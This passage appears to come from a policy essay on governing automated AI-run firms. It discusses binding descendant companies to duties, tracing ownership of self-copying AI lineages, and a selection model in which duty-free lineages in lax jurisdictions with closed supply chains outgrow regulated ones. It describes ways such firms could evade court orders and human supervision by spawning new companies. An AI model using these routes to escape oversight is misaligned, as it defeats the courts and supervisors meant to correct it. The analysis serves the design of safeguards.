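If the state's dependence on its people does matter, so does the timing of the rules. People can demand a public share in new companies, or a ban on fully automated police, much more effectively while the state still needs its people. Once firms supply most of the revenue, people making the same demands would have to rely on goodwill or on a constitution that somebody still enforces.

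### Duties for descendants

Most of these rules apply to a particular company, and an automated firm can make new companies cheaply. Bayern compares legal personality to fire, because anyone who has it can pass it on. Tern can register Plover without anyone's permission, and Plover starts with a clean record. If a court orders Tern to check its translations, the order does not automatically bind a descendant that uses the same software. Tern could also sell its servers and customer list to Plover and close. In the United States, a company that buys another's assets generally does not take on its debts, although courts make exceptions when the buyer is really the old company under a new name. It is much less clear how a court should treat twelve new companies that each run a copy of the old one.

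Ownership also becomes harder to trace. Fagan (2026) explains in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that property law relies on tracing things to an owner, which AI systems make difficult when they copy themselves and earn their own money. The law already assigns abandoned property to a new owner, and a legislature could likewise assign an orphaned lineage to the public trust. Moravec's asteroid division, whose parent had gone bankrupt, would then have had an owner, at least on paper.

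A law could more directly require firms to pass their duties on to the companies they found. It could allow an automated firm to found a company only if the new one has the same human supervisor, purpose clause and insurance, and it could hold the parent liable for some years for harm its descendants cause. Accurate copying would help with enforcement. A registrar can compare two charters word for word, as Freitas and Merkle's checksum would compare two sets of instructions, and refuse to register a company with a missing clause. Checking that the new firm's systems follow the clause is harder, so inspectors would have to test how the firm behaves, and test it again after each redesign.

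The rule would also have to withstand selection, since firms that avoid the duties may multiply faster. Suppose that 99 firms in 100 carry the duties and double in number every year, while one registers somewhere that doesn't require them and triples. After 12 years, the firms without duties outnumber the others. If banks, data centres and customers in the major economies deal only with firms that carry the duties, the firm without them might grow by half each year instead of tripling, and its share would shrink. Where a lineage registers therefore matters less than whether it needs anything from places that enforce the rule. A lineage with a closed production loop, including its own mines, power stations and chip factories in one lax country, could do without those places.
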